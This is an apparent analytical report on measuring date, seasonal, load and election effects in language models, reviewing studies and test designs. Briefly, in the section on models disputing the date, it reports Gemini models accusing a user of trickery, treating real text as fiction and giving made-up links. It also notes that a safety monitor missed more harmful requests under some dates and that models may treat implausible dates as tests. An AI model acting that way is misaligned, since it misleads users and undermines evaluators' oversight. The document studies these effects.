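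These gaps exaggerate the typical difference between dates because they compare the best and worst of 366. The 6-point gap amounts to only 12 answers on a set of 198 questions. Varying the wording of the system prompt is a more informative control, which Lynch lacked. For Llama 3.1 8B, six wordings moved accuracy on one test set by as much as the dates did (the standard deviation was 0.78% of the mean in both cases). The date seems to affect this model much like any other prompt edit.

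If models had learned to make less effort in winter, the same dates should lower accuracy in many of them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a given date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The median correlation between accuracy and the day of the year was 0.02. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because January and December are at opposite ends of the calendar and a slump covering both could leave it at zero. The comparison between models would probably reveal a large shared slump, but not a small one confined to the last two weeks of December. Both results also measure only accuracy, which is different from effort or flattery.

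The team also tested GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days in December 2025, and its accuracy varied by up to 4 points. Two runs on the same date always gave identical scores, so the researchers attribute the variation to the date. But OpenAI supplied the date, so the team could test each date only on that day, and an overnight change to the servers would have looked the same.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested how the date affected individual answers from six open models. They set the models to pick the most probable token every time, so that repeating a request gave an identical reply and any difference had to come from the date. Between two dates drawn at random from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the overall score moved by only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one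 day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of requests the software processed together did.

That cancelling suggests that τ is far from zero, because the same change of date helps on one question and hurts on another. Two answers to the same question with different dates also differed in word count, by 5% on average for the steadiest model and 27% for the least steady. Lynch's 5% therefore looks unremarkable for a single prompt, although Lynch averaged over hundreds of random answers and these figures compare single replies.

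The one hint of a winter effect comes from Zahran and colleagues, who measured how far each date shifted a model's token probabilities from those under a baseline date in July. For Llama-3.2-3B, January dates caused five times the shift of a typical date, and December dates caused about twice the shift. But the winter months may stand out because they are far from July, or because Llama's built-in instructions give December 2023 as the end of its training data. Repeating the measurement with a January baseline would help to separate these explanations. In most cases, the dates that shifted the models' output most reduced accuracy no more than random dates did.

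The shift did affect a safety monitor, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and flags harmful requests. The researchers had set its threshold using a date in April. Under dates in mid-December and mid-January, it missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful requests instead of 2.4%. No date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed how often any of the six models refused safe requests, but with 100 such requests per model, the test could have missed a small change.

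Mentioning a date or season in the prompt can also have little effect. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which used a model to imitate survey respondents, adding the survey's date to the prompt moved accuracy from 0.741 to 0.746. The effect can be modest even when the season is plainly relevant. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered questions about summer or winter travel plans. The two sets of answers differed by 0.098 on a scale where identical sets score zero, compared with 0.33 when the researchers changed the traveller's age and 0.26 when they changed education.

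### When the model disputes the date

A date-swap test assumes that the model accepts the date in the prompt, and some models have not. In November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. The model kept answering that the year was 2024, and its replies accused Karpathy of trickery. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, a single Google search changed its answer.

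Users have reported other cases in which Gemini models got the current year wrong. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, posted in April 2025, the model's reasoning attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when Gemini 3 was asked to edit a newsletter about recent events, its reasoning treated the text as fiction set in 2025. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a coding agent that gave made-up links as references and then explained why it thought 2026 had not yet arrived. These anecdotes do not show how common the problem was. A likely cause is that almost everything in the training data about future years was a forecast or a story.

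van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that a model can accept a date in one sense and not in another. They gave models the words "In 1987 there", with many different years, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. The year at which the past tense stops winning is the model's implied current year. In 13 models with no training as assistants, it fell within about ten months of the end of the training data on average. The researchers then stated a year in the system prompt. When asked directly, models gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verbs matched it in only 1.7%.

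Asking the model for the date can show an operator that the model received it, but not that the date influences everything the model writes. Seasonal effects are also easy to confuse with effects of the date's distance from the training data. That distance grows as a deployed model ages, and in January the year changes as well. If the model starts to treat the date as implausible, an operator could mistake the result for a New Year effect. An implausible date might also make a probe look more like a test to the model.

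A very implausible date in the prompt can lower a model's accuracy. When Zahran and colleagues searched all years for the most disruptive dates, a date in the year 3846 cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one test by 36.5 points, mostly because the model refused to answer. No ordinary date had nearly as large an effect. Training can also make a model's behaviour depend on the year stated in its prompt.

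### Running a sound test

A date-swap test should start with several hundred different prompts, preferably taken from real requests. The operator should leave prompts whose correct answer depends on the date out of the main test, but keep a few dozen of them as a separate check. If a request for ideas for the coming weekend gets the same answer with a July date and a December date, the date is probably not reaching the model.

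Testers also need to find out which date the model already has. Some providers add one to API requests without telling the customer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent a question to the open model Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various providers. The model correctly gave the date as 10 July 2026, even though the system prompt was empty and it had no internet access. If the provider adds the real date, a prompt with a swapped date contains two conflicting dates. Asking the model for the date with an empty system prompt, and again with the swapped date in place, should reveal this.

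The operator then sends each prompt in twelve versions, one for each month, with a random day and year and a constant date format. Randomising the day prevents the result from depending on one odd date, and randomising the year helps separate the effect of the season from the effect of how far the date is from the training data. The operator should repeat part of the test with the date written differently, such as 2026-12-14 instead of 14 December 2026, because a seasonal effect should persist when the format changes.

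Two more sets of requests serve as controls. One keeps the date fixed and changes something irrelevant, such as a reference number in the same part of the system prompt. The other is a null test. All versions of a prompt should go out within the same hour and in random order, because the time of day could otherwise affect the results. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports daily and weekly cycles in a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o. Human or automated scorers should not see the date. When Zahran and colleagues used a model to compare pairs of answers, they showed it each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if it was the same both times.

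The analysis should treat the prompt as the unit. For each prompt, the operator takes the December score minus the average score for the other eleven months, which leaves one number per prompt. The effect is the mean of those numbers, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Length is better measured on a log scale, so that a few prompts with long answers don't dominate the mean.

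If the outcome is simply yes or no and each prompt has one answer per date, an exact McNemar test does the same job. It ignores the prompts that gave the same result on both dates and asks whether the rest split evenly. For example, changing the date to 15 December 2024 turned 8 of Llama-3.2-3B's 96 answers on one test from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

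2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so a loss of 6 points is not significant here, even though Zahran and colleagues had picked that date because it disturbed the model's output unusually strongly.

The operator should name December as the month of interest before looking at the results. Some month has to produce the shortest or most flattering answers, and if the months differ only by chance, that month will be December one time in twelve. An operator who searches all twelve months for a difference needs to correct for multiple tests.

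If new reference numbers, used as a control, change as many answers as new dates do, the answers are sensitive to any edit. If December dates also shift the average in one direction, by more than the reference numbers do and in more than one date format, the season is a plausible explanation. The operator can then try a different instruction about the date, or leave the date out of requests that don't need it.

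If the system prompt contains today's date, an otherwise fixed probe changes slightly every day. Zahran and colleagues found that none of eleven widely used evaluation tools fixes the date by default. Using one constant date for the main probe series removes this source of noise but also hides any real effect of the date, so a smaller series should keep using the current date.

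## Looking for daily, weekly and yearly cycles

A monitor's results may follow the calendar even if the date in its prompts stays constant, because the servers running a model are busier at some hours and a heavier load can change the answers. Such cycles are hard to establish because the standard methods also find them in pure noise. The most detailed claim of a cycle comes from a study of GPT-4o, but its main result is doubtful given its own published figures.

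### Four methods

The simplest method is to plot the average result for each hour of the day and each day of the week. A grid of all 168 hours of the week can also show a daily rhythm that exists only on working days, but it needs a lot of data. An operator who scores 200 conversations a day for twelve weeks has about 100 for each hour of the week. If 8% of replies are flattering, each cell has a standard error of 2.7 points, and the grid will look patchy even if the true rate never changes. Grouping the hours into four blocks, with weekdays and weekends separate, brings the standard error below 1 point.

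A regression can test for a cycle of a chosen length P:

y(t) = μ + βt + a cos(2πt/P) + b sin(2πt/P) + noise

Here y(t) is the score at time t, μ is the overall level and βt is a steady trend. A cosine alone would have to peak or bottom out at t = 0, and adding the sine lets the wave peak at any time. The wave rises √(a² + b²) above its average, so the swing from trough to peak is twice that. The analyst should test a and b together, because the timing of the peak can make either one near zero even when there is a cycle. Few daily patterns are smooth waves, so adding pairs of sine and cosine terms with periods of 12 and 8 hours often helps. Neighbouring scores may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to a cycle, and the analyst then needs standard errors that allow for this, such as Newey–West standard errors.

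A daily rhythm that is stronger on working days needs extra terms. Its height rises and falls once a week, which amounts to multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one. With t in days,

cos(2πt) × cos(2πt/7) = ½ cos(2πt × 6/7) + ½ cos(2πt × 8/7)

The two waves on the right have periods of 28 and 21 hours. A 21-hour cycle in the results may therefore come from a daily rhythm that changes at weekends, rather than from anything that happens every 21 hours.

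Seasonal-trend decomposition splits a series into a trend, a repeating pattern and a remainder, which is whatever the first two don't account for. For a weekly pattern, the analyst first takes a moving average over exactly seven days, which smooths out the weekly variation and leaves the trend. The analyst then subtracts the trend from the series and averages the result for each hour of the week to get the weekly pattern. A popular version, STL, replaces the plain averages with local regressions and lets the pattern change slowly over time. The method is good for display because a sudden change stands out more clearly in the remainder than in the raw series. But it always produces a seasonal pattern, even when none exists. In twelve weeks of pure noise, the "weekly pattern" would account for about a twelfth of the variance.

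The power spectrum is useful when the analyst doesn't know which periods to expect. It divides the variance of a series among frequencies. For N equally spaced scores with their average subtracted, the power at frequency f is

P(f) = (2/N²) × |Σ_t y(t) e^(−2πift)|²

A wave of amplitude A produces a peak of height A²/2 at its frequency, while noise spreads over all frequencies. The raw spectrum is very jagged, so analysts often use Welch's method, which cuts the series into overlapping segments, fades each one out towards its ends, and averages their spectra. The result is smoother, but nearby frequencies are harder to separate.

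### What the schedule allows

The shortest cycle that a regular schedule can reveal is twice as long as the interval between measurements. Any shorter cycle will look like a longer one. With a probe every three hours, a four-hour cycle would look like a twelve-hour cycle. With a probe every 23 hours, a daily cycle would look like a 23-day cycle.

A longer series can separate periods that are closer together. Telling a 24-hour cycle from a 21-hour or 28-hour one takes at least a week of data, or roughly two weeks if the analyst fades out the ends of the series. Showing that a pattern repeats takes longer. For example, establishing a weekly cycle takes many weekends of data, because one quiet weekend is only a single event.

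Cost also limits the schedule. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day. It cost only about $5 a day, but its creator stopped after 40 days because of the expense. Four runs a day were barely enough to reveal a daily cycle, and 40 days include only five or six weekends.

### Three months of one physics question

The GPT-4o study had a far better schedule. In *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the same question for almost three months. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, was about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs in different circuits. The model had to pick the correct statements from a list of four, of which only one was correct. It earned a quarter of a point for each statement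 it rightly chose or left out. In pilot runs, the question was neither too easy nor too hard for GPT-4o, so its score could rise or fall.

From 5 August to 31 October 2025, a program sent the question ten times every three hours, with identical prompts and the temperature at 1. The researchers averaged each set of ten scores. Nine of the 702 time points were missing because of a technical fault, and the researchers filled them in with the overall average. The other time points came from 6,930 real answers.

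They then applied Welch's method with segments of 175 points, or about 22 days. To test which peaks were significant, they shuffled the series 1,000 times, which destroys any cycle but keeps the same scores. A peak counted as significant if its power was higher than the power at that frequency in 95% of the shuffled series. Six peaks met this threshold, and the researchers calculated that these peaks accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages. The sum of the waves fitted at those six frequencies had a swing of about 14% of the full scale.

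Tschisgale and Wulff interpret the peaks as a daily rhythm modified by a weekly one. Scores were highest at 9 a.m. in Germany, which is 3 a.m. in New York, when North Americans are presumably using ChatGPT least. The researchers offer this low use as an explanation but call it simplistic and speculative. They also proposed it after seeing the result, and low European use could have explained a peak in the middle of the German night just as easily.

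### Checking the 20.3%

A reader can check the result with the published figures. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260. If the model never changed at all, the average of ten independent answers would still vary by chance, with a variance of

0.260² / 10 = 0.00676

The powers of the six peaks add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total variance of the averages, the total must be

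0.00139 / 0.203 ≈ 0.00685

Chance differences between answers can therefore explain about 99% of the variation, which leaves very little for a cycle to explain. The nine filled-in points don't vary, so accounting for them lowers the expected noise to about 0.00667 and leaves 0.00018, or 2.6% of the total variation, unexplained.

This calculation assumes that 0.260 is the standard deviation of single answers and not of averages, that answers sent together are independent, and that the powers are on the same scale as the variance. The first assumption is safe, because averages with a variance of 0.00685 can't have a standard deviation of 0.260. If answers sent together resembled one another, the noise would be larger, leaving even less variance for a cycle to explain. The 2.6% is uncertain, since a variance estimated from about 700 points has a standard error of roughly 5%. A cycle that explained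 a tenth of the variance would still fit the figures, but 20.3% is about three standard errors away.

The six peaks may be mostly false alarms. Segments of 175 points give a spectrum with 88 frequencies, and Tschisgale and Wulff tested each at the 5% level. Pure noise would produce 88 × 0.05 = 4.4 significant frequencies on average. If the frequencies were independent, a little over a quarter of pure-noise series would have six or more.

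False peaks would also appear to explain much of the variance. Fading out the ends of each segment spreads power into neighbouring frequencies, and with the fade used here (a Hann window), the heights of all 88 points add up to about 1.5 times the variance. In pure noise, each point would average 1.5/88, or 1.7% of the variance. Points that passed the 5% threshold would average about twice that height, or 3.5%. Six false peaks would then appear to explain about 21% of the variance, almost exactly the published figure. This last step assumes that the researchers scaled the spectrum so that a pure wave has the right height, as their description of the method suggests.

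The best argument for a real cycle is that Tschisgale and Wulff had predicted a daily rhythm that varies over the week, and the peaks fit one. But any peak would fall within two steps of a predicted frequency on the study's grid, because such a rhythm can produce a peak at any whole number of cycles per week, and those frequencies are only about three steps apart. The prediction would be easier to test with a regression on only a few periods chosen in advance, such as 24 hours, seven days, 21 hours and 28 hours. With a series of this length, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a daily wave with a swing of only 2.7% of the scale. The data and code are public, so anyone could run this test.

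The published figures therefore give little support for a cycle as large as the one reported, though they are consistent with a smaller one. If a single wave accounted for all of the remaining 2.6% of the variance, its swing would be about 4% of the scale.

No replication or published reply seems to exist as of December 2026. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same GPT-4o snapshot every hour from June to December 2025 and flagged no change, but their test compared each 24-hour window with the next. Both windows contain every hour of the day, so a daily cycle cancels out. A weekly cycle could still show up, but probably not strongly enough to cross their high threshold. Their records cover the whole period of the physics study, so regrouping them by hour of the day would be an easy independent check. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a five-day test of GPT-4.1 that included a weekend.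 The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it. Average performance was fairly stable, but one weekend is too little data to show whether there is a weekly cycle.

### How a busy server could change the answers

A cycle in server load could cause a cycle in behaviour, and there is good evidence for part of the mechanism. The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because it rounds after each addition, a different order can give a different result. In 2025, He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced different results from identical requests on the same chip to batch sizes that changed with the load, in work cited by Chauvin and colleagues.

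Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran test questions alongside 1 to 15 others and recorded the probabilities four open models gave to each token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The variation was similar for all four models. Because the probabilities themselves change, this matters even when the software draws tokens at random, as in the physics study.

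Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, isolated the effect on a single server. The open model Gemma 4 31B checked whether documents about blood glucose meters met regulatory requirements. Eight programs sent it 70 prompts at the same time. The server gave identical output every time when its software made each answer independent of the batch. The text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the verdict on 5, when only that feature was turned off.

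Load can also determine which hardware processes a request. When Suzuki moved the system to another type of graphics chip, 30 of 650 verdicts changed with identical prompts. A provider that sends overflow traffic to different chips in busy hours could therefore create a daily pattern unintentionally. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on competition maths problems had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations, even though the software always chose the most probable token. The variation almost disappeared with more precise arithmetic.

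A provider could also deliberately save computation when demand is high. *NestedFP* (2025) proposes running a model with 16-bit numbers when the load is low and 8-bit numbers when it is high. The 8-bit setting is slightly less accurate, but in a test with fluctuating traffic, the system could use the 16-bit setting over 68% of the time. *MorphServe* (2025) describes a similar system that replaces some of a model's layers with compressed versions when requests surge.

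*NestMSQ* (Kurz, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2026) describes a model file that a server can read at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. The server can choose the precision of its intermediate results according to the number of parallel requests. On two sets of maths problems, this was more accurate than always using the lowest precision, at about the same speed. In such a system, the time of day would affect accuracy only through the load, which can rise and fall within seconds.

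These are research designs and don't show that any commercial provider works this way. After users complained about Claude in August and September 2025, Anthropic posted a notice on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), in which it blamed bugs and denied intentionally reducing quality because of demand. In a later analysis quoted by InfoQ (2025), the company ruled out reductions "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and described three infrastructure bugs. The denial covers deliberate cuts at Anthropic, so it doesn't rule out side effects of batching, and it has no bearing on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

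### Telling noise from lower quality

A busy server could make answers less consistent without making them worse on average. If changes in the arithmetic push a model towards the right answer as often as away from it, repeated runs of a large question set will disagree more but have the same mean score. Using compressed weights or a smaller model would be more likely to lower the mean. The experiments by Suzuki and by Fu and colleagues measured how much outputs varied, not whether they got worse under load, so they support a loss of consistency more directly than a drop in quality.

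A study that uses only one question can't tell whether heavy load makes the model worse or only changes which questions it gets right. Suppose that large batches always nudge the model towards the wrong circuit in the batteries question, but towards the right answer in some other question. The score on the batteries question would really dip at the busiest hour each day, but the model would be no worse at physics. With several hundred questions, an analyst can estimate a daily cycle in the score for each. If the cycles peak at different times and cancel in the average, the load is only changing which questions the model gets right. If most of the scores dip at the same hour, quality is lower at that hour.

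Disagreement between replies to the same question has to be measured separately from accuracy. If the model gets a question right with probability p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which depends only on accuracy and so adds no information. A better method is to have the software always choose the most probable token, send each question twice within a few minutes, and plot how often the two replies differ. Comparing this rate at quiet and busy hours shows whether it rises with load.

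An outside auditor can use response time as a rough indicator of load. The time to the first token is better than the total time, because long answers take longer whatever the load. If load causes the cycle, answers should be worse or less consistent when responses are slow, even after the analyst controls for the hour of the day. Answers on an unusually quiet Tuesday should look more like Sunday's. The first token's log probabilities are less reliable for detecting the effects of load because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, a provider could shorten answers at peak times by making the model more likely to stop, which would leave the first token unchanged.

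### A control on a private server

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest comparing hosted models with locally run ones. A cycle caused by load on shared servers should be weaker or absent on a machine that nobody else uses, and should differ between providers. GPT-4o's weights are not public, so the comparison needs an open-weight model that commercial providers also host.

All of these servers would receive the same questions at the same times for at least two or three months. One private server would process one request at a time, using software whose output doesn't depend on how requests are batched. Its random draws should come from a fixed list of seeds, with a different seed for each repeat, so that the answers vary but the time of day can't influence them. Any "significant" cycle on this server would be a false alarm, so counting them would show how often the analysis goes wrong.

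A second private server would receive artificial traffic with its own rhythm, for instance a peak every 31 hours. Because the peaks would fall at different times each day, the effect of load could be separated from the effect of the hour. If accuracy followed the 31-hour rhythm, the experiment would show that load alone can produce a cycle, and would measure its size. All the servers need identical weights and settings, because a provider may offer a compressed version of a model under the same name. The operator also has to verify that batch-independence works. In Suzuki's tests, it failed when several long prompts shared a processing allowance that was too small, and more than 100 of 776 outputs changed.

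A cycle at the commercial providers but not on the quiet private server would suggest that the providers' serving stacks were the cause. If the second private server showed a cycle of the same size, ordinary batching could explain it. A much larger cycle at the providers than on that server would suggest that they were doing something else in busy hours, such as switching precision or hardware. The experiment would show whether a cycle like the reported one is plausible, but it would not establish what happened to GPT-4o in autumn 2025.

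### Why yearly cycles are the hardest

Three months of data cover about 90 daily cycles and 12 weekly ones, but only a quarter of a yearly one. In a series shorter than a year, a yearly cycle looks like a slow trend. One full year of data is enough to fit a yearly cycle, but a bug, an update or a news event could have produced the same shape. Claude's bugs of 2025 lasted from 5 August to 5 September, so someone with only that year's scores might have concluded that the model performs worse during the summer holidays.

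Collecting more answers within each December doesn't solve this, because the relevant sample size is the number of Decembers. For each year, the analyst takes the December average minus the average for the other months, and asks whether these differences are consistently above or below zero. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference from year to year. With n years, an ordinary t-test at the 5% level requires an average difference of at least

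t × s / √n

where t is the critical value for n − 1 degrees of freedom. With two Decembers t is 12.7, and the average difference has to be 9 times s. Three Decembers reduce this to 2.5 times s, and five to 1.2 times. A provider would thus have to keep a snapshot in service for several years, whereas Suzuki notes that providers retire hosted versions on a few months' notice.

Comparing different snapshots across years mixes any seasonal effect with the differences between the snapshots. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports an 18-month record of how well GPT models predicted an electronic property of materials. The error jumped within a day, and the researchers traced the jump to a change of endpoint on 20 November 2024. Without that date, someone looking at monthly averages could easily have mistaken the jump for the start of a winter decline in accuracy.

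Even if a snapshot stayed in service for years, a seasonal effect would be hard to distinguish from the effect of its training data growing older. Monitoring several models with different release dates helps to separate the two, since a seasonal effect should appear in the same month for all of them and an effect of age should not. The operator can also run each new snapshot alongside the old one for a few weeks, measure the difference, and subtract it from later comparisons. But observing ten models in the same December still gives only one independent observation of December, because the same news and much the same surge or lull in demand affect all of them.

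Comparing countries with different holidays provides more variation within a year. Suppose that flattery rises among British users in late December but not among Chinese users, and rises among Chinese users at the Lunar New Year, whose date varies between late January and late February. If both groups use the same snapshot and system prompt, an update is an unlikely explanation. The holidays are a better one, although they may change what people ask rather than how the model behaves. Ramadan is especially useful over several years because it starts about eleven days earlier each year, which helps separate its effects from those of the seasons. Data from Australia help separate the effects of Christmas from those of winter, because Christmas falls in summer there.

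An operator can use the same idea to test for effects of load with fixed probes. Most American offices close for Thanksgiving, while European offices stay open. If a provider lets customers choose the region that processes their requests, the operator can send identical probes to an American and a European region. A change in the American results alone would suggest an effect of local demand, while a change in both would suggest an update or some other shared cause.

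A date-swap test can simulate any number of Decembers in an afternoon, but it measures only the effect of the date in the prompt. For other effects, the most dependable long-term record would come from an open-weight model kept unchanged for years. No provider can retire its weights, and the operator can also store the software and settings. Hardware is harder to preserve, so the operator should run each replacement alongside the old machine for a while before switching over.

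## Measuring behaviour around elections, exams and other events

An election or a national exam has a known date, so an operator can plan the measurements months ahead. But each event happens only once, and anything else that happened that week, such as a server bug or a new model snapshot, will look like an effect of the event. To separate the two, an event study compares questions that the event should affect with questions that it shouldn't.

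### The basic calculation

Suppose an operator suspects that a chatbot refuses more political questions after an election. The operator sends it 400 questions about the election and 400 about other subjects in the week before the vote, then sends the same questions in the week after. Events such as elections, Valentine's Day and school holidays also change what people ask, but using the same questions both times keeps that change from affecting the results.

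| Refusal rate | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election questions (A) | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Other questions (U) | 5% | 8% | +3 points |

The estimated effect is the change for the affected questions minus the change for the unaffected ones:

D = (A_after − A_before) − (U_after − U_before) = 8 − 3 = 5 points

Economists call this a difference in differences. It subtracts the 3-point rise on the other questions, which presumably came from something that affected the whole system.

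The standard error depends on how individual questions changed. Say that 40 election questions went from answered to refused and 8 went the other way, while the numbers for the other questions were 20 and 8. The variance of the change is then 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.114 for the election questions and 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.069 for the others, and

SE = √(0.114/400 + 0.069/400) ≈ 2.1 points

D is 2.3 standard errors above zero, which would usually count as significant. But this calculation treats the questions as independent, and anything that affected political questions that week would have shifted many of them together.

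A placebo test repeats the whole calculation on dates when nothing happened. If the election-week gap is 5 points and 3 of 19 quiet dates produce a gap at least that large in either direction, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.2, and election week was not unusual. With 19 quiet dates the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so a test at the 5% level needs at least that many. If each quiet date uses its own pair of weeks, the operator has to start probing almost nine months before the election.

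The subtraction also assumes that, without the election, the refusal rates of both groups would have changed by the same number of percentage points, but they might have changed by the same proportion instead. Refusals on the other questions rose by 60%, and a 60% rise on the election questions would have taken them from 12% to 19.2%. On that assumption, the election explains only 0.8 points. The best protection is to compare against unaffected questions that had a similar refusal rate beforehand, perhaps questions about elections abroad. A refusal rule that covers every election would affect those too, so a second comparison group on another sensitive subject, such as drug doses, helps.

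Calculating D for every week, relative to a reference week well before the event, shows when the gap opened. Providers often act early. Google, for example, announced limits on Gemini's answers about India's 2024 general election the month before voting began. Comparing only the weeks just before and after polling day could have missed such limits, because they would have been in force during both.

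### The 2024 US election season

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed record of models during a campaign. The researchers queried 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had no internet access. Perplexity's model searched the web, and the other three were versions of three of those eight with a Google search tool added. The study cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Every model dates from before July 2024, so the results do not describe current models.

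The team wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for instance after the words "I am a Democrat". For 158 of them, such as those about a candidate's education, the answer should not have depended on the campaign. The other 415 asked about things that could change, such as who would win a state. The team also used 32 questions from standard tests of maths, medicine and general knowledge. This is close to the division an event study needs, although the team asked the standard test questions only once a week.

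To compare such varied answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each embedding was from the model's average embedding for the same question. This method can show when answers changed, but not whether they became more accurate or more cautious.

Answers from the models without internet access shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. On 3 September, several Claude and GPT models changed together, mostly in their answers about predictions and exit polls, but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. Cen and colleagues could not explain either September shift. The October shift appeared only in GPT-4o, because OpenAI had just moved that alias from its May snapshot to its August one.

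The changes in wording were mild. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically said that Kamala Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee. Afterwards, it typically said that the nominees were not confirmed. The party had nominated Harris on 5 August, so both answers were out of date and the change did not come from newer information about the nomination. On 25 September, the model gave its usual refusal to predict how different income groups would vote, but added that poorer voters may lean Democratic.

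Cen and colleagues suggest that developers may have adjusted their safeguards in response to events. But it would be odd for two rival companies to do so on the same day, and the researchers requested a dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A change in the researchers' own software could also explain the shift, since they switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September. However, one might expect a software change to affect Gemini and the questions about election procedure too, and neither showed a clear shift.

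For GPT-4o on 3 September and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 September, the shift appeared in questions about the campaign but not in the others. In an event study, this would count as a sign of an election-related change, but many of the campaign questions asked for predictions, and those answers may be more sensitive to any change in the model. The comparison would be more convincing if the two sets of questions had varied by similar amounts in quiet weeks.

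Answers also varied from day to day in models without internet access, even at temperature zero. The team could not identify the cause, though batching effects, which other researchers have since measured, would produce such variation. The answers from GPT-4o with search shifted again around 11 October, apparently because more of them reached the study's 128-token limit. Plotting the share of truncated answers would catch this kind of false alarm.

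The study also compared answers before and after Harris's nomination. The researchers asked which candidate best fitted various descriptions, such as "trustworthy", and Joe Biden's relative score fell on all of them except "incompetent". They state that this is not a causal analysis. The "before" period lasts 14 days, while the "after" period lasts 99 days and includes all three abrupt shifts. A two-week "after" period would have avoided them. The averages also combine models with and without internet access. Answers from models without access could not have reflected the nomination unless the models were updated, so those models would have made a natural comparison group. The data are public, so anyone could run these comparisons.

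### Later elections and other political events

In early 2026, Japan's prime minister called a snap election four days before the 13-day campaign began. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models with web search which party a voter should choose. They sent the same set of prompts on each of the campaign's last seven days, 2–8 February, for 36,300 queries in total. The models differed considerably from one another, and those differences stayed stable over the week. The study has no measurements from before the campaign, so it can't show whether the campaign changed the models' advice.

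Separate measurements can easily suggest a trend, as two studies of the 2026 US midterms show. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that error rates on voters' questions fell between late 2025 and early 2026, from 6.9% to zero for Google AI and from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT. Another study found that 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, according to an NPR report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

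These results do not show that chatbots got worse as the vote approached. The October study covered seven products, and three quarters of the clear errors came from Claude and Copilot, which States United did not test. ChatGPT still gave wrong or outdated information one time in ten, but the two studies used different questions and may have marked the answers differently. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team at MIT is also studying the midterms, but its members said it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy.

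Continuous monitoring can detect changes in behaviour around events that nobody planned for. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, which measures refusals using more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, report two of its early results. In August 2025, during attacks on Gaza, GPT-4.1 may have started refusing substantially more requests about Israel. A month later, GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, and its refusals returned to normal a week later.

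Metaxa and Engler think these changes may reflect company policy but acknowledge that they can't prove a cause. The changes could also be due to chance. Weekly checks on 421 topics produce about 21,900 results a year, so a one-in-a-thousand fluctuation would turn up about 22 times. Most sensitive topics are in the news in any given week, which makes it easy to find a matching event afterwards. A fair test would require naming the topic and the event in advance, or counting how often other topics jumped as much.

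Pooling many events is better still, because a coincidence is unlikely to recur every time. *Changing Tunes* (2026), a study of political drift in models from several providers, bases its questions on real regulatory changes. Those changes could supply many dated events to pool.

### Rules that apply on certain dates

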